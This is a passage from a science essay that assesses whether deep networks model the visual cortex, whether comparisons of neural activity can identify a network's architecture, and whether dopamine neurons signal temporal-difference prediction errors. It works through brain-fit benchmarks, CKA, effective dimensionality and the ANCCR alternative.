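A defender of the contravariance principle can reply that the brain never had to reach 90% accuracy on ImageNet. Some of the last gains may come from backgrounds, watermarks and quirks of the labels, which help a network agree with the human labelers but matter little to a monkey. This reply is plausible, and the human maps support it. But it means that a benchmark can become harder without becoming more like the task that shaped the brain, so anyone who relies on the principle has to show that the two tasks are still the same.

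In the scaling studies, convolutional networks with little training fit the brain much better than vision transformers do, and some fit fairly well before any training. CORnet-S, which adds feedback connections modeled on those in the brain, does especially well with few images. With enough training, the differences shrink and transformers can overtake CORnet-S. A high score at large scale is poor evidence for convolution over attention, since networks with either operation can reach one. The early advantage of convolution is better evidence that its built-in assumptions suit natural images, though we would also expect that advantage from a design that began with recordings from visual cortex.

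### Changing one property at a time

In natural photographs, many cues to an object's identity occur together, so a network that recognizes cats only by their fur might predict the activity of neurons that respond to a cat's outline. Bowers and colleagues argue that benchmarks such as Brain-Score average over variation in these cues, and that only experiments that change one property at a time can show whether the network and the brain use the same ones.

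In the best-known example, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People call this a cat, but one standard network classified it as an elephant with 63.9% confidence and did not have "cat" among its top three answers. CORnet-S also relied mostly on texture, although its developers had presented it as the best current model of the ventral stream.

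Changing the training images or the architecture can make networks depend more on shape, though perhaps not on the same kind of shape information that people use. In an experiment by Nicholas Baker and colleagues, networks could identify some objects from silhouettes alone. Making the outlines jagged, which disrupts the local contours but preserves the overall form, greatly reduced the networks' accuracy. Rearranging the parts, which disrupts the overall form, reduced it less, whereas people did worse with rearranged parts than with jagged outlines.

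People and networks differed more sharply in how they responded to relations between parts. John Hummel and Brian Stankiewicz taught people to recognize simple figures made of connected lines, then showed them two kinds of altered figure. In one kind, a single line moved so that its relation to a neighboring line changed, for example from below to above. In the other, two lines moved, which changed more of the picture but kept all such relations the same. People often mistook the second kind for the original but rarely mistook the first. Gaurav Malhotra and colleagues gave the same task to networks, which mistook both kinds for the original, even after training that explicitly taught such relations.

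Networks also differ from people in how they handle artificial images. Researchers have made patterns that mean nothing to people but that a network assigns to a familiar category with over 99% confidence. Standard networks can also memorize about a million images of random static with arbitrary labels, which no person could do. When Malhotra's team added a pixel to each training photograph, in a position that depended on the category, the networks learned to use the pixel and ignore the object.

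Even where networks and people are about equally accurate, they tend to make different mistakes. Geirhos's team measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two observers would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If a person and a network each label 80% of images correctly and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so they will agree on 68% by chance. Bowers and colleagues report that ten leading networks on Brain-Score had a kappa of only 0.17 with people on pictures reduced to their edges. At 80% accuracy, that would mean agreeing on about 73% of the images. Gokce and Schrimpf's rising behavioral curve is compatible with this result because it measures which objects get confused across ordinary images, not whether errors fall on the same unusual images.

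Bowers and colleagues conclude that deep networks "account for almost no results from psychological research". Of the many findings they list, those on shape and relations are hard to reconcile with the claim that these networks recognize objects as people do. Their general conclusion is less fair, because some of the findings, such as the limit of about four items in visual short-term memory, concern abilities that nobody designed an image classifier to have. For others, including some illusions and the tendency to see incomplete outlines as closed, they report signs of a human-like effect and call for more study. Their conclusion also doesn't count against narrower claims, such as that networks and V1 both detect edges.

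### Replies, repairs and newer models

The journal published 29 commentaries with the article. Many, including Love and Mok's, objected that a model of vision must at least accept photographs and recognize what is in them. Bowers and colleagues answer that this ability is a bonus, and that a model should be judged by how well it explains experimental results. Their example is JIM, a network from 1992 that represents objects as parts and the relations between them. It accounts for people's sensitivity to these relations but works only on simple line drawings. They also deny wanting to abandon deep networks, and list improving them as one of several approaches worth pursuing.

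Each side's favored models fail the other side's main test. JIM's performance doesn't establish that its method would work on real scenes, and the success of deep networks doesn't establish that they use a human-like method. The second failure matters more for the question of mechanism, because the controlled experiments were meant to rule out recognition by some other method.

Linsley and Serre accept most of the criticism but blame the training, not the architecture. They cite harmonization, a method that trains a network on ImageNet while also rewarding it for relying on the image regions that ClickMe players highlighted. Linsley and colleagues report that harmonized networks use more human-like features, respond to fooling images in a more human-like way and predict IT significantly better. Gokce and colleagues trained networks on alternating batches of ImageNet pictures and recorded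 brain responses. Fit to the brain data improved steadily as they added recordings, in all but one of the datasets they used for this, and the gain carried over to other datasets.

These repairs show that the architectures can get past the plateau. They also weaken the inference from engineering success, because the improvement came from adding data about people and monkeys. That data would have been unnecessary if ordinary training for accuracy had led to the human solution.

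Scale alone has closed some of the gaps. In another commentary, Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos pointed to a transformer trained on four billion images that did much better on behavioral tests. Networks trained on very large collections also handle blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded pictures better, and CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images, made errors more like people's than earlier networks had. Bowers and colleagues replied that a substantial gap remained.

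Progress differs from one test to another. Training on altered images has reduced the reliance on texture, and one network trained to resist images designed to fool it came closest to the human ClickMe maps, though neither method made networks fully human-like. Relations between parts look like the hardest problem to fix, because direct training did not solve it, and Malhotra's team suspects that networks need an additional mechanism. But that result comes from networks of about 2021 and doesn't show that the much larger systems of 2026 would fail. Even if they passed, researchers would have to check how, because a system trained on billions of captioned images might learn to get the relations right in a way that no infant does.

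### Is classification the goal of the ventral stream?

Yamins and colleagues described IT cortex as the product of an evolutionary or developmental process that selected for recognition. Their networks seemed to support this, since optimizing them for accuracy had produced IT-like outputs. But the inference needs a control group of networks that never learned to classify.

Training without labels provides that control. In a method called SimCLR, a network receives two altered copies of each photograph, perhaps cropped or recolored differently. It learns to give the two copies similar codes and to give different photographs different codes. Gokce and Schrimpf found that networks trained with SimCLR or DINO, another label-free method, reached the same ceiling in brain fit as networks trained on labels. Vision transformers reached it in fewer training steps without labels than with them. Linsley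 and colleagues agree that label-free methods have not produced better models of primate vision, but the argument about goals requires only that they do equally well.

Labels are therefore unnecessary, as biology would suggest, since monkeys and infants learn to see without a million labeled images. But training without labels is an imperfect control, because SimCLR trains a network to ignore changes in position, size and color, and these changes are much of what makes classification hard. ImageNet photographs also usually have one main object, so the choice of photographs carries some information about objects even without labels. The common demand may be to track what stays the same about an object when its appearance changes.

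*Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* (2026) describes a more radical control, in which networks learned only to predict scans of brain areas that respond selectively to faces, bodies, words or places. These networks predicted responses to new images about as well as the best task-trained networks. They were trained without any theory of what each area is for, so accurate prediction can't by itself reveal an area's purpose.

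Bowers and colleagues doubt that vision has any single goal of this kind. They favor the view that the visual system reconstructs the objects that caused the image, including their three-dimensional form and how their parts fit together. Naming an object is one use of this reconstruction, along with grasping the object or reasoning about it. They add that evolution seldom optimizes for one thing from scratch. The human spine, for example, is prone to injury because it is a modified version of one that suited four-legged animals, rather than a new design for walking upright.

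Some evidence supports a role for recognition. The 2024 study of macaque V4 found that V4 leans toward semantic tasks, which concern what things are. Training networks on handwritten digits barely improves their fit to the brain, so the kind of visual training matters. These comparisons narrow the range of plausible goals but don't single out classification.

### The case at each of Marr's levels

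At the top level, that of the problem itself, the networks support the modest conclusion that a system under pressure to represent natural objects stably across changes of position, size and pose tends to develop responses from which a linear map can predict much of the activity in IT. This is a "why" explanation of the kind described earlier, and the 2014 search and the label-free networks both support it. It concerns only one demand on the ventral stream, which may have to meet several others.

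The middle level covers both representation and algorithm. Networks and the ventral stream share some representations, from edges in the early stages to features that tolerate changes of viewpoint in the later ones. The overlap is partial, since scores level off at about half of the possible maximum, and *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) shows that two networks with similar scores can capture different parts of the brain's response. The evidence is mostly against a shared algorithm. Marr and Poggio rejected their first stereo algorithm by a standard that also counts against networks that fail on texture, global form and relations where people do not. A brain could still run a similar algorithm with different learned features, but convolution and attention score equally well, so the scores give no reason to prefer either as a description of what cortex does.

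The success of convolutional networks is almost no evidence about how neurons implement vision. The networks' units differ only in their weights and pass on numbers, whereas cortical neurons vary greatly in form and send spikes whose timing matters. Hubel and Wiesel's recordings are still better evidence about the wiring of visual cortex than any ImageNet score.

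## Whether activity comparisons can identify an architecture

Convolutional networks and vision transformers predict recordings from visual cortex about equally well. It may be that neither is closer to cortex, or that one is and the scores are not sensitive enough to show it. Brain recordings can't settle this, because nobody knows in advance which architecture is closer. Researchers have therefore tried the usual comparisons on systems whose workings they know completely.

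### A line-up with a known answer

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, replaced the brain with an artificial network. They treated its activity as if it came from neurons, and checked whether standard measures could pick out its architecture from six candidates:

- **AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18** are convolutional networks.
- **CORnet-S** is recurrent.
- **ViT-B/32** is a vision transformer.
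- **MLP-Mixer-B/16** alternates between mixing information across patches of the image and mixing the features within each patch.

The target always had the same architecture as one candidate but usually different random starting weights. Conditions were much more favorable than in a laboratory, because the activity contained no noise and the team sampled 3,000 units per layer. They estimate that real recordings would provide coverage equivalent to only 1 to 200 units.

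The first measure was the fitted linear map that researchers use for brain fit. The second, centered kernel alignment (CKA), involves no fitting. For each network, one makes a table of how similar its responses are to every pair of images. CKA measures how closely the two networks' tables agree, from 0 to 1:

CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖).

*X* and *Y* hold the two networks' responses, with one row per image, one column per unit and each unit's average response subtracted. The bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries.

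Suppose network A has two units carrying unrelated signals *u* and *v* of equal variance, and network B has two units carrying 10*u* and *v*. A linear map converts either network's activity into the other's exactly. But their CKA is only 0.71, because *u* dominates B's table of similarities.

With the linear map, the right architecture usually scored highest, but a wrong one did for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. Someone who had recorded from certain layers of ResNet18 would have concluded that the network most resembled CORnet-S and therefore had recurrent connections, which ResNet18 lacks. With CKA, the right architecture scored highest for every target, but some wrong ones scored nearly as high, even when the right one was an exact copy of the target.

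To measure how well a score separates right from wrong, Han and colleagues defined an identifiability index:

(score of the right architecture − average score of the wrong ones) / (sum of the same two numbers).

If the right architecture scored 0.8 and the others averaged 0.6, the index would be 0.2/1.4, or about 0.14. An index of zero would mean that the measure doesn't distinguish the right architecture from the others. The index was higher in deeper layers and for realistic images. It was lower for the 135 pictures of texture and noise that Brain-Score used for V1 and V2.

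No candidate model exactly matches the brain, so a more realistic test excludes the target's architecture from the candidates. Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 vision transformers with three new targets to test whether scores could at least identify the right family. The two families' scores overlapped at almost every layer. For seven layers of ResNet34 and seven of the transformer ViT-L/16, CKA scores did not differ significantly between the families.

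The team also scored 15 networks on real macaque recordings. In IT, the standard deviation of their scores was only 0.016, although the networks included both convolutional and attention-based designs. V1 was the exception, because three networks with a first stage built to imitate V1 clearly beat the rest. A score can therefore reflect architecture when the architectural difference is large and concerns the recorded brain area.

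Han and colleagues interpret their results in two ways. The optimistic interpretation is that both measures identify networks reasonably well under ideal conditions. The pessimistic one is that success depends heavily on the target and the images, and that even a difference as basic as convolution versus attention doesn't significantly affect the score. The pessimistic interpretation seems more relevant to brains, since real recordings are far from ideal. AlexNet also predicted macaque neurons about as well as it predicted another AlexNet. A model with exactly the brain's architecture might therefore score no higher than today's models, so a middling score isn't good evidence against an architecture either.

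### Adding realistic noise

In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) ran a similar test with realistic noise, using people's choices of the odd one out among three pictures instead of neural recordings. They used linear maps to fit 20 vision models to 4.5 million of these choices. They then used each fitted model in turn to generate artificial choices that varied as much as people's do, and compared how well all 20 models predicted them.

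The model that had generated the artificial choices ranked first less than half the time with 100,000 choices, and still less than 80% of the time with 4.2 million. The errors were systematic, since one version of CLIP often ranked first when another model had produced the data. Giving every model the same number of adjustable weights didn't help.

The winning model came from the right family, convolutional or transformer, in 70.3% of cases. If mistakes are equally common in both directions, a win for one family has a likelihood ratio of about 2.4, which would raise confidence in that family from 0.2 to 0.37. This is modest evidence for millions of observations. Avitan and Golan caution that the problem could be more or less severe with neural data.

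### The simulated zebrafish

These line-ups contained ready-made networks. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) instead had a language model write and repeatedly revise the code for new ones, keeping the versions that predicted best. They modeled part of the circuit of a simulated larval zebrafish that swims and turns in response to moving stripes. Of the 36 units in that part, eight in the early pretectum, a visual area, feed 24 in the late pretectum, which feed four that control swimming and turning.

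The search used three patterns of motion and kept a fourth for a final test. In one version, the language model could write any model it liked. In the other, it received a wiring diagram showing which connections exist, but not how strong they are or whether they excite or inhibit. The best-scoring models did as follows, with activity on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Without the wiring | With the wiring |
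|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, familiar motion | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| Prediction error, new motion | 0.13995 | 0.00027 |
| Error in the inferred connections | 8.33 | 0.26 |

The best model that wasn't given the wiring was almost perfect on familiar motion but failed on the new pattern. It largely missed the input from the early pretectum and relied on connections among the late pretectal units, although the simulated fish has no such connections. As with ResNet18, anyone who trusted the score on familiar motion would have wrongly reported recurrence. The model that was given the wiring recovered the connections' relative strengths and whether each was excitatory or inhibitory.

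The model in the first column was unusually bad. Among the 50 best-scoring models from each search, the median error on new motion was 0.00833 without the wiring and 0.00030 with it. The median error in the connections was 7.58 without the wiring and 0.34 with it. The models without the wiring were therefore consistently wrong about the mechanism, even when they had a lower error on new motion than the one in the first column.

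The model with the wiring also had the lower error on familiar motion, so it would have ranked above the other on prediction alone if both had been in the same comparison. But noise in a real recording would probably hide a difference of 0.00004.

A correct model can also score badly if it is missing some of the inputs, and recordings from real brains always leave some out. When the researchers withheld the visual input from the true circuit, it predicted worse than a baseline that assumed activity would stay the same. This happened because the circuit's activity dies away without input, whereas the fish was watching stripes the whole time.

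Lueckmann and colleagues had noise-free data from every unit they modeled and a correct wiring diagram taken from the simulation, whereas real diagrams contain errors. Even so, their result supports Han and colleagues' advice to test claims about architecture separately, with anatomical methods. Han and colleagues also suggest designing images to which particular architectures should respond differently. For example, evidence that distant parts of an image affect each other's processing would count against purely local connections.

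### Does high dimensionality explain good fit?

A linear map can hide differences because it can rescale, mix or ignore a model's signals. As Schaeffer and colleagues suspected of the grid-cell networks, a model with more independent signals gives the map more to work with. One way to count these signals is effective dimensionality:

ED = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the variance of the model's activity along one independent direction. Three directions with equal variance give an ED of 3. If the variances are 8, 1 and 1, the ED is only about 1.5, because most of the activity varies along a single direction.

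*High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality* (Elmoznino and Bonner, 2024) examined 568 layers from convolutional networks. Layers with higher effective dimensionality predicted activity in monkey inferior temporal cortex much better, and the same was true of the corresponding region in humans. The pattern held among untrained networks, and among versions of the same layer with the same number of units. Ordinary overfitting can't explain it, because the predictions were tested on new images.

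They argue that a model with one dimension can succeed only if that dimension is the right one, whereas a model with many will probably include most of what the recorded neurons respond to. In their simulations, this advantage doesn't depend on the brain's own code being high-dimensional. A network might therefore fit the brain well because it represents many things, not because it processes images as the brain does.

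Yamins and Nayebi reply that dimensionality alone can't explain why early layers best predict early visual areas and later layers best predict later ones. If more dimensions were always better, the layer with the most dimensions should best predict every area. Elmoznino and Bonner cite studies that question this ordering, and they note that effective dimensionality predicts fit even within a single layer. Yamins and Nayebi attribute some of the exceptions to the ordering to the small texture dataset used for V1 and V2. This is plausible, since those images also scored worst on Han and colleagues' identifiability index.

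In *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023) separated two influences on prediction error: how a model's variance is spread across its dimensions, and how well those dimensions line up with the neural responses. Because the two can vary independently, the team could calculate the error for a model with the spread of an early layer and the alignment of a late one, or the reverse.

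For IT, late-layer alignment reduced the error. Trained networks also predicted neurons better than untrained ones because they were better aligned, so dimensionality is not the whole explanation. For V1, however, alignment from early or late layers made little difference, while the spread of variance found in early layers gave better predictions. The match between early layers and V1 may therefore owe more to this spread than to shared features, though this result also comes from the texture images.

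Defenders of brain-fit measures have counterexamples too. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) cites a simple recurrent network that predicts rodent entorhinal cortex well despite low dimensionality, and a large survey of vision models in which effective dimensionality (ED) did not track fit. Elmoznino and Bonner answer that the survey mixed very different architectures, in which the same ED can mean different things. Both findings could be right. Among networks of similar design, a better fit may largely reflect a richer set of features, even though ED is a poor guide to fit across designs.

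### Running the map backward

If a model fits neural activity well partly because it has many signals to choose from, neurons should be poor predictors of the signals that the brain doesn't share. Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, tested this by predicting model units from neurons in monkey IT. York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the images used as 1,320 natural or naturalistic pictures of things such as bears, cars and faces. Models predicted neurons much better than neurons predicted models, whereas two monkeys' neurons predicted each other about equally well. The comparison between monkeys suggests that the asymmetry is not just a result of recording too few neurons.

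Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, showed that training can reduce the asymmetry. For a ResNet-50 trained without labels, they added a penalty that concentrated the network's variance in fewer dimensions. The share of variance in its units that neurons could predict rose from 12% to 29%, though the network became worse at predicting neurons. Since this reverse score can change that much while the architecture stays the same, it can't identify an architecture by itself either.

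### The NeuroAI Turing Test

A brain-fit score is hard to interpret without knowing how high a good model should score. Feather and colleagues propose using other brains as the standard. In their NeuroAI Turing Test, a model passes if, on the researchers' chosen measure, it differs from animals' brains no more than those brains differ from one another. A complete model of an organism must also behave like that organism.

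Researchers calculate the distance between every pair of animals and between the model and each animal. The model passes if its distances are not systematically larger than those between animals and a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two sets.

Some models look better by this standard than they do against a noise ceiling. If a model scores 0.54 out of 1 and another monkey's neurons score 0.60, the model has reached 90% of what another brain achieves. Feather and colleagues report figures of about 90% on common benchmarks for macaque IT and mouse visual cortex. Models fall far short of the standard in the dorsomedial frontal cortex of primates, and they have not met it for hearing or language.

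The choice of measure still matters, because a loose enough map makes everything look alike. Thobani and colleagues, in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025), take up Cao and Yamins's idea of modeling the map on the maps between animals. Feather and colleagues advise using the strictest map that suits the question. When Avitan and Golan restricted the map, the true model ranked first more often, but every model predicted people's choices less accurately.

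One objection is that the test is too easy. With few animals or noisy recordings, the animals will seem to differ greatly, and a poor model can pass. Failing to find a significant difference is also weak evidence that there isn't one. Feather and colleagues answer that these are faults in the data, and that researchers should collect more data and repeat the test under new conditions. They add that passing can't show that a model is correct, since science can only rule models out.

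A larger problem for identifying an architecture is that several different models could pass. The path-integration networks with few grid cells come close to passing in rodent entorhinal cortex, even though grid cells are that area's most distinctive feature.

### Does the choice of measure matter?

Yamins and Nayebi suggest that the search for the right measure is "a bit moot". If their alignment theorems apply, a linear match implies a unit-by-unit match, so a loose measure and a strict one would lead to the same conclusion.

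Yamins and Nayebi make an exception for CKA and for representational similarity analysis, a related method that also compares tables of similarities. If one network contains ten copies of a unit and another contains one, a linear map can ignore the duplicates, but the tables will differ. Yamins and Nayebi regard such differences as irrelevant to the task and propose correcting for them. In Han and colleagues' results, CKA may therefore have identified every architecture partly by differences in scaling and duplication, which need not tell us anything about how the networks recognize objects.

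In practice the measures don't fully agree. Yamins and Nayebi cite a comparison by Soni and colleagues in which models' scores under linear regression and CKA correlated at 0.67. They say the disagreement could come from these irrelevant differences or from uneven sampling of neurons, and that nobody yet knows which.

Even if they are right about measures, their theorems assume similar architectures, so agreement between measures wouldn't show which architecture the brain has. If very different architectures also led to the same representations, we could tell them apart only by studying anatomy or by running experiments that interfere with the circuit.

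## Temporal-difference learning and dopamine

Dopamine is a chemical messenger that a small population of midbrain neurons releases across much of the brain. In the 1990s theorists noticed that the firing of these neurons resembles the central quantity in temporal-difference (TD) learning. Since then, laboratories have often switched the neurons on and off during learning, and have designed tasks in which TD learning and a rival theory predict opposite responses. Researchers have therefore tested this match more severely than most matches between vision networks and the visual cortex, where they seldom intervene to test a network.

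### The TD error

A TD learner keeps an estimate, *V*, of how much reward is still to come. It counts later rewards for less, multiplying them by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. At every step it computes

δ(*t*) = *r*(*t*) + γ*V*(*t* + 1) − *V*(*t*).

Here *r*(*t*) is the reward received, *V*(*t* + 1) is the new prediction and *V*(*t*) is the old one. The result, δ, is the TD error. If δ is positive, things have turned out better than predicted, and the learner raises the old prediction by a fraction of the error. If δ is negative, the learner lowers the old prediction.

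Suppose a light comes on at an unpredictable moment, and a reward of 1 follows after a short delay. Let γ be 1, and let the learner correct each prediction by half the error. Nothing signals that the light is coming, so the prediction just before it stays at 0, and the error at the light equals the prediction at the light. The error during the delay is the prediction during the delay minus the prediction at the light. The error at the reward is 1 minus the prediction during the delay.

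| | At the light | In the delay | At the time of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Trial 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Trial 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Trial 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| After learning | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After learning, reward withheld | 1 | 0 | −1 |

On the first trial the reward is completely unexpected, and the delay's prediction rises to 0.5. On the second trial the delay's prediction is higher than the light's, so the light's prediction rises to 0.25, and the light itself produces an error on the third trial. The errors in each rewarded trial add up to 1, so learning moves the error earlier without changing the total. Once learning is complete, a missing reward produces an error of −1 at the moment the reward was due.

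### From animal learning to backgammon

The idea that animals learn from errors in prediction came from psychology. In one classic experiment, a rat learns that a light predicts food. The experimenter then adds a sound to the light, and food follows the pair. The rat learns almost nothing about the sound, an effect called blocking. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner's theory of 1972 explains it with the rule

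change in a cue's strength = learning rate × (reward − total prediction from all cues present).

The light already predicts the food, so the food produces no prediction error and the rat doesn't learn about the sound. But the rule treats each trial as a single event and ignores the timing within it. It also can't explain why an animal learns to respond to a new cue that predicts only an established cue and never the reward. TD learning can explain this, because the established cue produces a positive error when it appears.

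*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) notes that data on animal behavior inspired Sutton and Barto's algorithm. Engineers were therefore adopting a theory of animal learning, which weakens the premise that the solutions in the machine and the brain arose independently.

The algorithm's most famous early engineering success was TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro of IBM introduced in 1992. The program used a neural network to estimate the chance of winning from each position, and trained the network with the TD rule by playing against itself. It became nearly as good as the best human players. TD-Gammon showed that a program can use the rule to learn from an outcome many moves away, but it was not evidence about which neurons, if any, use the rule.

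### What the monkeys' neurons did

Around 1990 Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. In one experiment a monkey reached into a covered box that held a piece of apple. More than 80% of the neurons fired briefly when the monkey's hand touched the food, but not when it searched an empty box or touched a bare wire. After the monkey learned that an opening door on the box signaled food, 77% of the neurons fired when the door opened and not when the hand touched the food.

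Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski (1996), in *A Framework for Mesencephalic Dopamine Systems Based on Predictive Hebbian Learning*, proposed that dopamine neurons signal errors in predicting reward. One result they set out to explain came from a task with two lights, one showing which lever to press and the other when to press it. The neurons did not respond to the second light when it always came exactly one second after the first, but they did when the gap varied between 1.5 and 3.5 seconds. TD learning explains the difference because a light that arrives exactly when expected doesn't change the prediction of reward.

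The neurons also fired below their normal rate when a monkey made a mistake and received no juice. This drop came when the juice was due, more than a second after the cue, with no outside event to trigger it. The drop, the burst at the cue, and the lack of response to a predicted reward match the last two rows of the table.

Schultz and colleagues also made two predictions that went beyond the existing recordings. If several cues in a row predict a reward, the response should move to the earliest reliable one. If an animal has learned such a sequence and a cue in the middle is missing, firing should dip.

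This support came almost entirely from the algorithm's detailed match with the neurons, not from its success at tasks. The 1997 paper mentions engineering applications only briefly, and TD-Gammon would have played just as well if dopamine had nothing to do with prediction. Theorists made the connection after seeing the recordings, but Sutton and Barto had written the equation years earlier to explain behavior, so nobody had adjusted it to fit dopamine. The match is therefore better evidence than the one for grid cells, where the researchers' choice of training targets largely produced the pattern.

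To predict when a reward will come, the model needed the extra assumption that the brain represents a cue as a chain of separate signals, one for each moment after the cue, each with its own adjustable weight. Schultz and colleagues acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how brains represent a cue over time. The dispute later centered on the choice of these internal "states."

### Switching dopamine neurons on and off

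Recordings can show that dopamine activity resembles an error signal, but not that animals learn from it. Optogenetics, which lets researchers control chosen neurons with light, allows a direct test. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used it in a blocking experiment, in which rats normally learn little about a cue added to one that already predicts the reward. They activated the rats' dopamine neurons just as the fully predicted reward arrived, when the natural error should be close to zero, and the rats learned about the added cue. In 2016 Chun Yun Chang and colleagues found that briefly inhibiting dopamine neurons has the effect of a negative error.

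These experiments are good evidence that dopamine acts as a teaching signal, but what the animal learns from it is less clear. The simplest TD learner is "model-free", meaning it stores how much reward each cue predicts but not which event comes next. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020), Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues ran three experiments in which they activated rats' dopamine neurons while the rats were learning how events go together. The rats associated the cues with the particular events that followed, even when those events had no value, and the cues did not gain value of their own.

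In *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022) presented the cue after the reward instead of before it. Animals can still learn this way, but inhibiting dopamine neurons at the transition from reward to cue abolished the learning. Seitz and colleagues conclude that dopamine errors are a general teaching signal rather than a value signal.

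Dopamine also affects learning before any reward is involved. Animals repeatedly exposed to a cue with no consequence are later slow to learn that it predicts something. *Dopamine signaling in the nucleus accumbens core mediates latent inhibition* (2022) reports that changing the dopamine response to the cue during this exposure could strengthen or weaken later learning. A signal that carried only reward prediction errors should not have this effect.

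An animal's response to a cue may also be an imperfect measure of what it has learned. Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026), in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, defend the prediction-error account but argue that bursts of dopamine also drive the response directly. If so, this direct effect may explain some of the behavioral change in experiments that manipulate dopamine.

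### From an average to a distribution

A standard TD learner stores only the average reward to expect. In 2017 AI researchers introduced distributional reinforcement learning, which learns the range of possible rewards and how likely each one is. It improved scores on Atari video games. One way to build such a learner is to give it many predictors that react differently to good and bad surprises:

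*V* ← *V* + *a*⁺δ if δ is positive, and *V* ← *V* + *a*⁻δ if δ is negative.

Suppose a reward is either 1 or 0, with equal probability. A predictor with equal learning rates settles around the average, 0.5. An optimistic one with *a*⁺ = 0.3 and *a*⁻ = 0.1 settles around 0.75, where its upward and downward corrections are the same size, since 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.1 × 0.75. A pessimistic predictor, with the two rates swapped, settles around 0.25. A reward of 0.6 would then produce a positive prediction error in the pessimistic predictor and a negative one in the optimistic predictor. The spread of the predictors carries information about the reward distribution that a single average loses.

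In 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues looked for this pattern in recordings of mouse dopamine neurons. The neurons switched from dips to bursts at different reward sizes. Those that responded more steeply to good surprises than to bad ones tended to have higher switching points, as the optimistic predictor would. Random differences between neurons could explain the varied switching points, but would give no reason to expect this correlation.

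Later work has looked for the distribution outside the dopamine neurons. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (Muller, Butler and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to cortex. In 2025 Adam Lowet and colleagues studied the striatum, a major target of dopamine neurons, and found that its activity reflects both the average reward and how variable the reward is. Removing the dopamine input disrupted the information about variability but not about the average. Striatal cells with D1 dopamine receptors mainly represented the high end of the distribution, and those with D2 receptors the low end. A modeling paper, *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns*, likewise assigns separate predictions to the two cell types.

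Engineering success played a part here by drawing attention to an idea that few neuroscientists would otherwise have tested. But higher scores on Atari games gave little reason to believe that mice use the method. The evidence for that came from recordings of neurons. It favors the distributional version over other theories in which dopamine signals a prediction error, but it doesn't rule out theories that reject TD prediction errors.

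### Learning backward from rewards

The best-developed theory of that sort comes from Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) proposed that animals learn by looking back in memory for what came before an important event, rather than by predicting forward from each cue. The model is called ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), for adjusted net contingency for causal relations.

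ANCCR learns how often a cue comes before a reward, then uses Bayes' rule to work out how often a reward follows the cue:

*P*(reward | cue) = *P*(cue | reward) × *P*(reward) / *P*(cue).

If a mouse hears 100 tones and gets 10 rewards, each just after a tone, then *P*(cue | reward), the probability that a tone preceded a given reward, is 1. Rewards are a tenth as common as tones, so the chance of reward after a tone is 1 × 0.1, or 10%. In this theory, dopamine signals that an event is important enough for the animal to learn its causes.

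Simulations of ANCCR reproduce the classic results, including blocking and the effects of reward size and probability. The recordings that made TD learning famous therefore can't decide between the two theories. Jeong and colleagues ran eleven tests, designed so that the theories made clearly different predictions, while measuring dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, the part of the striatum where the evidence for TD errors had been strongest. Six of the tests went as follows:

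| Experiment | TD prediction | ANCCR prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained mice repeatedly get unexpected sucrose | Response to sucrose shrinks | Response grows | It grew |
| The wait since the last sucrose happens to be longer | Smaller response | Larger response | Larger |
| Delay from cue to reward grows from 3 to 9 seconds | Response to cue falls | Little change | No significant change |
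| Rewards stop | Response to cue disappears as licking stops | Response persists | It persisted |
| A second cue comes before the first one's reward | Negative response | Weaker but positive response | Weaker but positive |
| Dopamine suppressed from the second of two cues until the reward | No learning | Slower learning | Every mouse learned |

The result of the first test is especially hard to explain with TD learning. A TD error is the reward received minus the reward predicted, so it should be largest when the reward is least expected. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so gradually learning that sucrose is good doesn't explain the rise.

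But the TD predictions in the table depend on assumptions about the states the mice use. When rewards stop, for example, a mouse might infer that it is in a new situation and keep its old prediction for the old one. Jeong and colleagues accept that they can't rule out every possible set of states, but they argue that unlimited freedom to choose states makes TD accounts currently unfalsifiable. This is a fair criticism of TD learning as a general framework, though any version that specifies its states in advance can still fail a test.

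One disagreement is about whether recorded dopamine responses move as the error does in the worked example, from the reward back through the delay to the light. Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues reported in 2022 that the responses do shift gradually backward. Jeong and colleagues looked for the same shift in their mice and saw only a growing response at the cue.

### Bursts at 25 trials, dips at 107

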